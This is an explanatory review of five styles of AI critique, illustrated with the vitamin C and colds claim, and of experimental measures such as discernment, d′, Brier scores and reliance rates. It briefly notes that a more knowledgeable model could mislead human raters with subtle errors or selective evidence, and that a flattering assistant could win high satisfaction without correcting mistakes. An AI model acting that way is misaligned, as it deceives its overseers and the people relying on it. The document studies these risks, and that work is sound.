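# Which styles of AI critique improve human judgment on contested claims

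## The five styles of critique and how they are tested

An AI critique is a response in which an AI system examines a claim, or a person's reasons for believing it, to help the person judge the claim better. The system can check the claim, trace it to its source, argue against it, present the strongest version of the opposing view, or question the person who believes it. By default, most assistants instead deliver a verdict that the user accepts, which Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) call "directive rhetoric" in *It Matters How You Say It*. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) proposes an AI "provocateur" that looks for thin arguments and hidden assumptions in a person's work and offers counterarguments. Experiments are needed to determine whether such challenges improve people's judgment, and the paper lists benchmark tasks for provocateurs among the things still missing.

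The answer also matters to the people who train and supervise AI. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers that the raters preferred. The method works only as far as the raters can spot mistakes. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, point out that a model with more knowledge than its raters can win them over with subtle errors or selective evidence. Raters also bring strong beliefs of their own, and a sound general belief does not protect them: someone who rightly thinks that masks help against COVID-19 may still misjudge a narrower claim about how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. A rater who cannot check an answer alone needs help, and much of that help will come from another AI system that may itself be wrong. (One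 proposal, debate, has two AI systems argue opposite answers in front of a judge.)

### Contested claims

A contested claim is one on which people hold opposed and often confident views. Evidence could settle some of these claims, but others depend partly on what people value.

The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates the difference with two medical researchers. If both want to cure a disease but dispute whether a treatment would cure it, they disagree in belief. If they agree that each of two treatments may cure a different disease, but there is money to develop only one, they may still disagree in attitude about which to fund. Stevenson thought moral disputes almost always involve both kinds of disagreement. For example, a union and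 a company arguing over wages want different things, and they may also dispute how much the cost of living has risen.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses a similar scheme to sort posts from an online debate forum. "Self-driving cars are safer than human drivers" is a proposition of fact, "The death penalty is morally unacceptable" is a proposition of value, and propositions of policy concern what people should do. Policy claims tend to mix questions of fact and value. For example, whether a city should ban cars from its centre depends on how much cleaner the air would get and how much convenience people are willing to give up for it.

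In its specification for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to give evidence from reliable sources on factual questions, but to give context without taking a stance on most moral questions. Where there are several perspectives, the models should present the strongest arguments for each and give it attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it.

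Experimenters favour factual claims because they can mark judgments about them right or wrong. Rahman and colleagues used statements about COVID-19 that experts had verified against journal articles, and Sabouri and colleagues used general-knowledge claims with supporting evidence from Wikipedia. A verdict on Thomas Jefferson's legacy is Sarkar's example of a claim that does not reduce to "correct" or "incorrect". For a claim like that, a researcher can record that people changed their minds or became less sure, but cannot score whether they came closer to the truth.

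### One claim, five critiques

One example is the claim that a daily vitamin C tablet prevents colds. The claim can be checked, yet Douglas and Hemilä (2005), in *Vitamin C for Preventing and Treating the Common Cold*, reported at least 60 years of controversy over it. *Market analysis of vitamin C-containing dietary supplements in Germany and the USA* lists the idea among common societal myths, while *Are the UK's vitamin C recommendations evidence-based?* faults the British recommendations for ignoring eighteen trials in which people on high doses had shorter or milder colds. A person who believes the tablets work might put this claim to an AI assistant.

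Fact-checking means telling a person whether a claim is true, with the evidence for that verdict. The obvious place to look is Cochrane's *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold*, a 2013 review of placebo-controlled trials from an organisation that specialises in such reviews. A fact-check might read:

> For most people this is false. A Cochrane review combined trials with 10,708 people from the general community. Those who took vitamin C regularly were only about 3% less likely to catch a cold than those who took a placebo, and the margin of error includes no difference.

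Source-tracing means following a claim to its origin and finding out who stands behind it. (Lateral reading, a related habit, means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it and its claims.) The result looks quite different:

> The claim is popular largely because of Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who wrote a book about vitamin C and colds in 1970. Pauling estimated that a gram a day would lead to about 45% fewer colds. That figure comes from a single trial of 279 students at a Swiss ski school, published by Ritzel in 1961.

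Anderson (1972) linked the 45% to the ski school trial. Pauling's own paper, *The significance of the evidence about ascorbic acid and the common cold* (1971), is a statistical analysis of four trials, but the ski school trial carried the most weight in his case and supplied the size of the effect. *Vitamin C supplementation and the common cold* (1997) calls the leap from skiing children to everybody "too bold". The claim could still be true despite its weak origin.

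Devil's advocacy means arguing, by assignment and not from conviction, against the view a person or group favours:

> You are wasting your money. Researchers have run trials since the 1940s, and in ordinary people the tablets do not prevent colds. Starting them once you are ill does not reliably help either. You remember the winters when you took them and stayed well, and forget the others.

The advocate has left out the finding that people who take the tablets every day have shorter colds. Omissions like this are expected because the advocate is assigned to argue one side.

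Steelmanning means stating an opposing view in the strongest form its holders would accept. For a believer in vitamin C, the opposing view is the sceptic's:

> A careful sceptic would grant that vitamin C has some effect. Adults who take a tablet every day of the year have colds that are about 8% shorter, which is roughly half a day on a seven-day cold. But you were hoping for fewer colds, and ordinary people who take vitamin C still catch about as many as everyone else.

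The content of a steelman therefore depends on who is listening. Someone who dismisses the whole idea as a myth should hear the believer's best case. *Vitamin C and Infections* (Hemilä, 2017) describes five trials in which vitamin C halved the number of colds among people under heavy short-term physical stress, most of them marathon runners or soldiers. In four other trials, vitamin C reduced colds by 30% among British men, at a time when British diets contained little of it. The ski-school trial is one of the five with physically stressed people, which partly explains how a respectable experiment led to a wrong general claim.

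*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) warns that a model asked to steelman a weak plan may fix its flaws without saying so, then approve a plan nobody proposed. Steelmanning "Vitamin C prevents colds" could similarly turn it into "Vitamin C prevents colds in marathon runners", which has decent evidence behind it but isn't the claim used to sell tablets to office workers.

Socratic questioning means asking questions meant to lead a person to examine their own reasons, without supplying the answer:

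> What makes you think the tablets work? How many colds did you catch in the winters before you started taking them? If they did nothing, how would the last few years have looked different?

### The ingredients of a critique

These critiques are built from verdicts, evidence, opposing arguments, questions, and pointers to sources that the person could consult.

| Sample critique | Verdict | Evidence | Opposing argument | Question | Route to a source |
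|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Yes | Trial results | Only by implication | No | Yes, the review |
| Source-tracing | No | About the origin only | No | No | Yes, the book and the trial |
| Devil's advocacy | Fixed in advance | Selected | Yes | No | No |
| Steelmanning | No | Yes, with concessions | Yes | No | No |
| Socratic questioning | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The rows describe these particular samples, and the styles overlap. A fact-check that rates a claim "false" is also an argument against a believer's view. Historians learn to ask who constructed an account, why, and from what sources, and Sarkar proposes that AI systems prompt ordinary readers with similar questions. These questions are Socratic in form and lead directly to source-tracing. OpenAI's instruction to give the strongest arguments for each side, weighted by evidence, combines steelmanning with some fact-checking.

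A question can also contain information. For the false claim that Phil Knight created ASICS, Sabouri and colleagues wrote the Socratic advice "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" The claim doesn't mention Nike, so the question is a fairly large hint, at least for a reader who knows that Knight co-founded Nike.

Styles of critique are hard to compare because two critiques may differ in the information they carry as well as in their form. Sabouri and colleagues tested eight forms of advice, including a direct form and a "distorted" one. For the claim that Martin Van Buren was the tenth American president, the direct form would state that he was the eighth, while the distorted form gives the same biographical sentence with the word "eighth" missing. If readers of the distorted form did worse, the cause could be the missing fact rather than the rhetoric. The researchers acknowledge that several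 of their forms have this flaw.

The vitamin C samples also differ in both information and form. The fact-check includes a trial result from more than ten thousand people and the Socratic questions include none, so a win for the fact-check might show only that people do better when someone gives them the answer. A researcher could isolate the effect of form by giving both groups the trial result, stating it as a verdict for one group and asking the other what to conclude from it. But the second version would no longer be Socratic questioning, which by definition withholds the answer. The alternative is to compare the styles as they are and accept that the winner's advantage may come from its information, its form or both.

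### The before-and-after experiment

The evidence on these styles comes from three research traditions. Debiasing research, a branch of psychology, tests ways to reduce systematic errors of judgment, such as having people consider why they might be wrong. Research on group deliberation examines how discussion changes a group's decision, including when one member is assigned to dissent. Studies of AI-assisted decisions give people advice from a machine and test for appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. Much of the work on debiasing and deliberation did not involve AI, so its lessons for chatbots are best treated as predictions.

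The standard experiment on a critique has four steps.

1. Participants read a claim, judge it true or false, and state how confident they are.
2. They receive the critique.
3. They judge the same claim again and state their confidence again.
4. The researcher compares the change with the change in a control group, whose members received no critique or a different one.

Studies differ in how they measure confidence and how participants get the AI's input. Sabouri and colleagues gave 98 people 40 claims each and had them rate their confidence on a three-level scale. Participants could choose whether to see the AI's advice, and did so about 77% of the time. Rahman and colleagues used a confidence scale from 0 to 100 and let participants question the AI over three rounds before giving a final answer.

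Without the first judgment, researchers could not distinguish people whom the critique convinced from people who already agreed with it. But committing to an answer first may make people slower to give it up.

Measuring how much a critique helps requires a control group that judges the claim twice without seeing a critique, because people sometimes correct themselves on a second look. Suppose 60 of 100 participants judge a claim correctly before a critique and 70 do so afterwards. If a control group goes from 60 to 66, the critique accounts for only four of the ten points gained. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Sabouri and colleagues included such a group. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Sabouri and colleagues compared seven forms of advice with a direct statement of the key fact. Designs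 like these can rank critiques against each other, but they can't measure how much any of them adds to a second look. The participants who turned down advice in the experiment by Sabouri and colleagues can't serve as a control group, because they chose to go without it and may well have been surer of their answers from the start.

A rise from 60 correct answers to 70 can also happen in different ways. Ten people might correct a mistake while nobody else changes their answer, or 25 might correct a mistake while 15 others switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, which is called a harmful reversal. The average is the same in both cases, though few people would call the two critiques equally good. The basic design also stops at the second judgment, so it cannot show whether participants have become better at judging claims by themselves. Measuring that requires an unassisted test, in which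 participants judge new claims without the assistant.

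## How to measure whether judgment improved

The obvious score is accuracy, the share of claims that people judge correctly. But accuracy depends on the mix of true and false claims in the test, and a critique can raise it on one mix while lowering it on another. The remedy is to count the two kinds of claim separately. Let H be the share of true claims that people believe, and F the share of false claims that they believe. Discernment is the gap between them:

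> Discernment = H − F

If half the claims are true, accuracy equals ½ + ½(H − F), so accuracy and discernment rise and fall together. With any other mix, one can rise while the other falls.

### Critiques that make people doubt everything

Suppose people start out believing 60% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. After Critique A, they believe 45% of the true claims and 25% of the false ones, and after Critique B, they believe 70% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones.

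| | H | F | H − F | Accuracy (half the claims true) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| After Critique A | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| After Critique B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 70% | 1.05 | 0.00 |

Critique A cut belief in both true and false claims by 15 points, so people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. A researcher who tested only false claims would still prefer it to Critique B, which cut belief in false claims by only 10 points.

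Critique A would raise accuracy from 60% to 69% if four in five of the test claims were false, but lower it to 51% if four in five were true. The mostly true mix is closer to daily life. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) note in *Re-examining the bad news game* that most people see more true news than false, so general scepticism would probably do more harm than good. People already tend to doubt true news, according to a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay (2025), *Spotting false news and doubting true news*.

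The last two columns of the table come from signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study memory. The theory assumes that each claim gives a person some impression of truth. True claims give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions overlap, and the person believes whatever lies above a threshold. Two formulas separate the overlap from the threshold:

> d′ = z(H) − z(F)
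>
> c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The value d′ is the distance between the average true claim and the average false claim, so a higher d′ means better discernment. The value c is the position of the threshold, where zero means no lean and a positive value means a lean towards calling claims false.

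For Critique A, z(0.45) is −0.126 and z(0.25) is −0.674, which gives a d′ of 0.55 and a c of 0.40. d′ rises slightly from 0.51 because the same gap in percentage points gives a slightly larger d′ away from the middle of the curve. The larger change is in c, which rises from zero. Critique B doubles d′ and leaves c at zero. For comparison, *Prevalence of neuromyths among psychology students* reports an average d′ of 0.99 for psychology students who sorted facts about the brain from myths, and 0.74 for trainee teachers.

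With contested claims, a single value of c can mislead. A partisan may believe almost anything that favours their side and almost nothing that favours the other, and the two biases can cancel out to a c near zero. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* cites evidence that, for COVID-19 vaccines, the difference between people's c for pro-vaccine and anti-vaccine claims predicted their susceptibility to misinformation better than their ability to tell true claims from false ones did. A trial of AI critiques should therefore calculate c separately for claims that suit a participant's views and claims that don't.

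### Ratings instead of yes or no

Many experiments ask people to rate claims, often from 1 to 7, and measure discernment as the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show that this difference also depends on how people use the scale. They modelled three groups with the same ability to tell true from false. The difference was 0.997 points for the group that used the whole scale, 1.184 for a group that was reluctant to give high ratings, and 2.180 for a group that gave mostly 1s and 7s. A critique could therefore appear to double people's discernment when it only made their ratings more extreme.

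Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. It varied by 0.019 across the three model groups.

The choice of measure can decide whether a result counts as a success. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) briefed some of their 749 American participants on persuasion strategies common in false claims. The gap between ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. AUC, the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one, rose from 76% to 80%, which just passed the usual threshold for significance. The researchers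 had named the rating gap as their main outcome in advance, so their main result is no clear average gain. They also tested directly for general scepticism and found almost none, with true claims rated 5.08 or 5.09 on average in every group.

Other interventions have done worse on that test. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. In the United States and Poland, most of these reduced belief in both false and true claims. The effects in Hong Kong were not significant, and those in the United States were gone a week later.

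Researchers still disagree about "inoculation", which means teaching people the tricks of misinformation before they meet it. One popular example is *Bad News*, a browser game in which the player spreads fake news. Early evaluations found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data and found that in all but two cases players had become more sceptical without becoming more discerning. One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, but it used different headlines before and after the game, and the later ones may have been easier to judge. Seabrooke and colleagues reran the test with 150 Indian participants, showing half of them the two sets of headlines in the opposite order, and found no change in discernment or scepticism.

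*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and reached the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos improved discernment without adding to general scepticism. The much larger sample counts in favour of this result, but pooling studies does not remove any flaw they share, such as using easier headlines in the second test than in the first.

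### Confidence

None of these scores measures calibration, which is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration alone is a weak goal, because a person who flips a coin for every claim and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

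> Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² across all answers, where p is the probability a person gives to their answer being correct and o is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone judges ten claims with 80% confidence and gets six right. Each correct answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.28. If a critique lowers their confidence to 60% without changing any answers, the score improves to 0.24. Accuracy would miss this gain because the number of correct answers stays the same, but the gain matters to anyone deciding how much to stake on an answer.

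Someone who always reports 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is a useful benchmark because lower scores are better. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which uses a single AI advocate. After consultancy, they would have done better to report 50% every time. The 0-to-100 confidence scale may be part of the problem. Some people reported less than 40% confidence in their own answers, which, with only two possible answers, would mean they thought the other one was more likely. Experimenters can avoid this by asking directly for the probability that the claim is true.

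### Reversals and appropriate reliance

The net change in accuracy equals beneficial reversals (from wrong to right) minus harmful ones. Dividing each count by the number of people who could have reversed in that direction also helps. Without this step, a well-informed group can look easily misled just because more of its members started out right. In the earlier example of 100 people, 60 of whom started out right, the critique corrected 25 of the 40 who were wrong, or 63%, and misled 15 of the 60 who were right, or 25%.

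Among participants with mainstream views on COVID-19, consultancy changed 38% of answers and debate changed 24%, so consultancy was the stronger intervention by persuasion alone. The figures from Rahman and colleagues imply that beneficial reversals were almost equally common, at about 15% of sessions for each method. Consultancy changed more answers because it led to more harmful reversals, which occurred in 23% of sessions compared with 9% for debate.

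Reversals show what happened to people's answers, while appropriate reliance also takes account of whether the assistant was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it and found no agreed method. Ten of the studies used a pair of rates, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also sets out as formulas:

> Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice
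>
> Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

In 83 of the consultancy sessions, the participant started out wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer, and 75% of these participants switched. In another 140, the participant started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, and 51% switched. *To Rely or Not to Rely* (2024) divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Here that is 75% divided by 51%, or about 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that people could not tell good advice from bad.

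A simpler measure, the switch fraction, is the share of disagreements in which people adopt the assistant's answer. It was about 60% in these sessions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such figures describe how much people rely on AI, and that it is harder to determine whether they rely on it appropriately.

The two relative rates leave out sessions in which the assistant agreed with the participant from the start, because nobody can tell whether those participants relied on the advice. These were half of all consultancy sessions. Leaving them out can matter because, when participants were right and the consultant argued for the same answer, about one in ten still ended up wrong.

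### How accurate the assistant needs to be

A critique that helps when it is right may do damage when it is wrong. Suppose a right critique adds g to people's accuracy and a wrong one subtracts l. If the assistant is right with probability q, the average change is:

> q × g − (1 − q) × l

The assistant improves people's accuracy on average only when its own accuracy, q, is above the break-even accuracy, l/(g + l). Here g is how much people's accuracy rises when the assistant is right, and l is how much it falls when the assistant is wrong. With g = 0.20 and l = 0.30, the assistant must be right more than 60% of the time. If it is right 70% of the time, it raises people's accuracy by five percentage points, and if it is right 50% of the time, it lowers their accuracy by five.

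If people always adopted the assistant's answer, a right critique would fix every wrong answer and a wrong critique would spoil every right one. The break-even accuracy would then equal people's own starting accuracy, so following the assistant every time would improve their accuracy only if the assistant were more accurate than they were. People can still benefit from a less accurate assistant if they follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

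In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, a right consultant raised participants' accuracy by about 22 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 23.5, so the consultants' break-even accuracy was about 52%. They were right in 49% of sessions, slightly below break-even, and participants' average accuracy fell by a little over one point. The same calculation gives a break-even of about 60% for participants with mainstream views, close to their starting accuracy of 63%, and only about 34% for sceptics, who lost fewer correct answers when the consultant was wrong. Each subgroup estimate is based on just over 200 sessions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

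These estimates also slightly favor the assistant, because they attribute to it any improvement that a second look alone would have brought. If that improvement were two points, the overall break-even accuracy would be 56%. The formula should also use the assistant's accuracy on contested claims, which may be lower than its average on ordinary questions.

### Poor substitutes

Persuasion, satisfaction and time spent are poor measures of whether judgment improved, although developers can measure them without knowing which answers are right. People can be persuaded toward a wrong answer as well as a right one, as the consultancy results show. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may place high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice, so a flattering assistant could get excellent satisfaction ratings without correcting any mistakes. Time spent is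 ambiguous because a reader may spend five minutes weighing a critique, trying to decipher it or looking for reasons to dismiss it.

Self-reported reflection seems closer to the goal, but few people will describe themselves as closed-minded, and many will guess what the researcher hopes to hear. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) defends its authors' own questionnaire as a good predictor of reasoning performance, but acknowledges that researchers mostly measure open-mindedness by questionnaire and that contamination is a danger. A questionnaire that predicts who reasons well may still fail to detect whether a ten-minute conversation improved anyone's reasoning. After a Socratic dialogue, people may report deep reflection only because the assistant kept asking them to reflect.

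### Disputes without an agreed answer

Scores based on correct answers cannot assess the value part of a dispute. In the dispute over banning cars from a city centre, a researcher can score people's beliefs about air quality but not how much they value convenience. Researchers need proxies for that part, meaning skills or habits that should accompany good judgment.

The best-known proxy is the ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to pass for a supporter of a view they reject. In *The Ideological Turing Test* (2011), the economist Bryan Caplan suggested joining a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Caplan considered passing an imperfect sign of objectivity.

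Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in a paper also called *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned the idea into a written test. They asked 600 people for reasons on both sides of veganism, COVID-19 vaccines or Brexit. Other people then rated how much they agreed with each reason, without knowing which side its author was on. A writer passed if people on the other side agreed with the writer's reasons at least as much as with reasons from their own side. This comparison is essential because people sometimes reject their own side's statements. In a 1972 experiment described in *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test*, hawks rejected 11 of 40 statements by fellow hawks as too extreme.

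The test may be too easy for an improvement to show. Brand and colleagues found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics, although they had helped the writers by removing sarcasm and insults. In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words about why they belonged to a party, and half of them were pretending. Readers could not tell real members from fake ones, even in their own party. If people pass before they see any critique, they have little room to improve. A live interrogation like Caplan's would probably be harder to pass.

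Participants could also do well on the written tests by repeating familiar slogans, because they only had to give reasons that an opponent might give. To test whether someone can steelman a view, researchers would have to ask people who hold it whether that person's statement of the view is as strong as their own best case.

A more basic problem is that people can describe the other side perfectly and never apply that knowledge to their own view. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), 203 students argued for or against policies on divisive issues such as abortion. Judges picked the better argument and guessed who was pretending. Students who argued the opposite side moved towards it on average, but those who impressed the judges did not reliably change more than the others. The researchers counted movement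 towards the opposing side as an improvement, which makes sense for a study of hostility between opponents but would be a mistake as a measure of judgment, since the original view may have been the better one.

Another proxy is whether people can locate the point of disagreement. After a critique, a researcher could ask each side of the car-ban dispute separately what they disagree about. If both answer that they expect the same improvement in air quality but value convenience differently, they have separated disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, in Stevenson's terms. But both sides can give the same answer and be wrong. Someone may say that their view depends on air quality, then keep that view when the air-quality figures contradict what they expected. The researcher can check for this by supplying the figures and asking for their view again.

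Consistency is the easiest proxy to score. A researcher can ask the same question in different words, or swap the parties in a scenario, and see whether the verdict changes. Someone who approves of climate protesters blocking roads but condemns farmers for doing the same should be able to name a relevant difference. But a fanatic who applies one bad principle to every case would score perfectly, and a thoughtful person who is halfway through changing their mind might score badly. Repeating the question a few weeks later would help distinguish temporary confusion from a lasting double standard, but it would not show whether the person's principles were good.

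## Fact-checking with a verdict and evidence

Fact-checking is the most direct of the five styles. An AI system retrieves evidence, either from what it learned in training or from a live web search, and then issues a verdict. In a conversation, it can also respond to the person's own reasons for believing the claim. The person may then revise their belief.

Any of these steps can fail. There may be no evidence yet to retrieve about a story that broke this morning, and a verdict can be wrong or evasive. A chatbot could improve on a printed fact-check at the third step. Someone may believe in vitamin C because they took it last winter and stayed well, and a review of trials doesn't address that experience. A chatbot can reply that plenty of people on the placebo stayed well too. The last step depends on the reader, who may weigh the evidence or just read the word "false".

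Psychologists studied human fact-checks for years before chatbots began fact-checking. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) conclude that corrections reduce false beliefs but don't eliminate them. Corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong, and their effect fades as people forget them. Backfire, in which a correction strengthens the false belief, is fairly rare. A fact-check could also spread the claim to people who had never heard it, but *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found no sign of this. People who read only the fact-checks rated the false claims at 4.39 on average, and people who had read nothing rated them at 4.38. Changing a belief does not necessarily change the attitude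 that goes with it. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* reports that the corrections did not change people's views of the war.

### An early chatbot and a later one

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of a chatbot as a fact-checker. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true, and asked one group whether they believed each headline and another whether they would share it. Some participants saw an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline, some could click to reveal it, and a control group saw only the headlines.

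ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did far worse on the true headlines, calling three true and four false, and was unsure about the remaining 13. People who saw these answers were no better than the control group at telling true headlines from false ones. Their discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower, which is within the margin of error.

Two harmful effects don't show up in that average. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by about 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only two headlines. ChatGPT's correct verdicts on 18 false headlines did not significantly reduce belief in those headlines.

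Another group read fact-checks written by a person, and their discernment was 18 points higher than the control group's, mostly because they believed more of the true headlines. The comparison favors the human fact-checks, because all of them carried the right verdict. The researchers also added this group about a year after the others, at the request of reviewers. The result shows how much accurate fact-checks can help, but it doesn't show that people would reject equally accurate ones from a machine.

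Some participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer. When ChatGPT had correctly labelled a headline as false, those who opened the answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. The answers probably didn't cause this, because people may have chosen to open them for headlines they already believed.

Three years later, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a much better checker on 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline at least once, then rated their trust again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. Its instructions were to open with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", cite at least three sources, and include a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible. Depending on the version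 and the study, it labelled 85–91% of false headlines and 80–91% of true ones correctly.

The table gives the average change in trust after each kind of verdict. Researchers assigned the chatbots in the first study, and participants picked one in the second.

| Headline | Verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
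| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Since most verdicts were right, the net effect was good. Based on the first study's figures, the gap between trust in true and false headlines would have grown by about 1.1 points even if accuracy was at the low end of each range and every other verdict was completely wrong. Some of that growth may come from people using the ends of the scale more freely after a confident verdict, and no group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot to show the effect of a second look. The best evidence that people followed the chatbot comes from its wrong verdicts. When it called a true headline false, trust fell by a whole point, which neither a second look nor freer use of the scale would explain.

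He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their results differ from the earlier ones. Their chatbot had web search and fact-checking instructions, while ChatGPT 3.5 had neither. Their headlines were all recent, while the earlier set varied widely in age. And their participants could talk to the chatbot, while the earlier participants read fixed answers. Neither team varied these features one at a time, but accuracy looks like the main cause. ChatGPT 3.5 recognised 15% of true headlines as true, and GPT-5.1 recognised at least 80%. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that many of their true headlines were too new to be in the model's training data, a problem that web search would fix. Wrong verdicts harmed participants' judgment in both experiments, but the older checker gave fewer right ones to offset the harm. It was correct on only 52% of the headlines if "unsure" counts as a mistake, so it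 is unlikely to have reached the break-even accuracy.

### Wrong verdicts, missing verdicts and slanted ones

Researchers call the loss of belief in accurate content after a mistaken warning the "tainted truth" effect. In the table, a wrong "False" lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a right "True" raised it. A wrong "True" raised trust in a false headline by only a third to three-fifths as much as a right "False" lowered it. Since people also see more true news than false, a checker that is too quick to call things false will probably do more harm than one that is too lenient by the same margin.

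Inconclusive verdicts can also change what people believe, but their effects are harder to interpret. "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both studies of the GPT-5.1 chatbot, whereas ChatGPT's uncertainty had raised belief in them in earlier work. For true headlines, the two newer studies had opposite results. The format may matter, since a one-word label looks more like a warning than a hedged paragraph does.

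He and colleagues also gave their chatbot a political slant. One version searched only left-leaning outlets and was told to reflect a left-leaning outlook, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Most participants noticed the slant, but it made little difference. Liberals and conservatives both moved towards correct verdicts from either version. For true headlines that were politically distant from the participant, however, trust rose less if the chatbot also seemed distant. False headlines showed no such pattern.

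This eases the worry that partisans will ignore a checker from the other side, but it is less reassuring about whether they will believe a biased one. Both versions used slanted sources and language, but their verdicts were mostly correct because they had to consult independent fact-checking sites where possible. A chatbot with partisan verdicts might be just as persuasive, and it would attract users. When participants could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

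### Answering the person's own reasons

Conspiracy theories are a harder test than single headlines, which few people have much invested in. Believers often know far more of the supposed evidence than the sceptics they argue with, and each believer may rely on different parts of it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried using a chatbot to answer the particular evidence each believer relied on.

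Each of 2,190 Americans described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and what had convinced them of it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). For most participants, the model then received their reasons and rating, with an instruction to talk them out of the belief. The conversation lasted three rounds, or about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something else, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

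Belief in the theory fell by about 20% after the debunking conversation. The drop relative to the control group was 16.8 points in the first study and 12.3 in the second. In the first study, 27% of the people who had the conversation ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Average belief had not risen again two months later, even though the effects of human corrections tend to fade. Belief also fell by about six points among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world.

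The experiment is better evidence about belief than about discernment, because nearly all the theories were false and the model was told to argue against every theory, true or false. Its arguments seem to have been accurate: a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true and the other as misleading. In about 1% of cases, the participant named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. Belief in those did not fall on average, but with so few cases the estimate is extremely imprecise. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) also suggests that a successful dialogue does not teach people to spot falsehoods by themselves.

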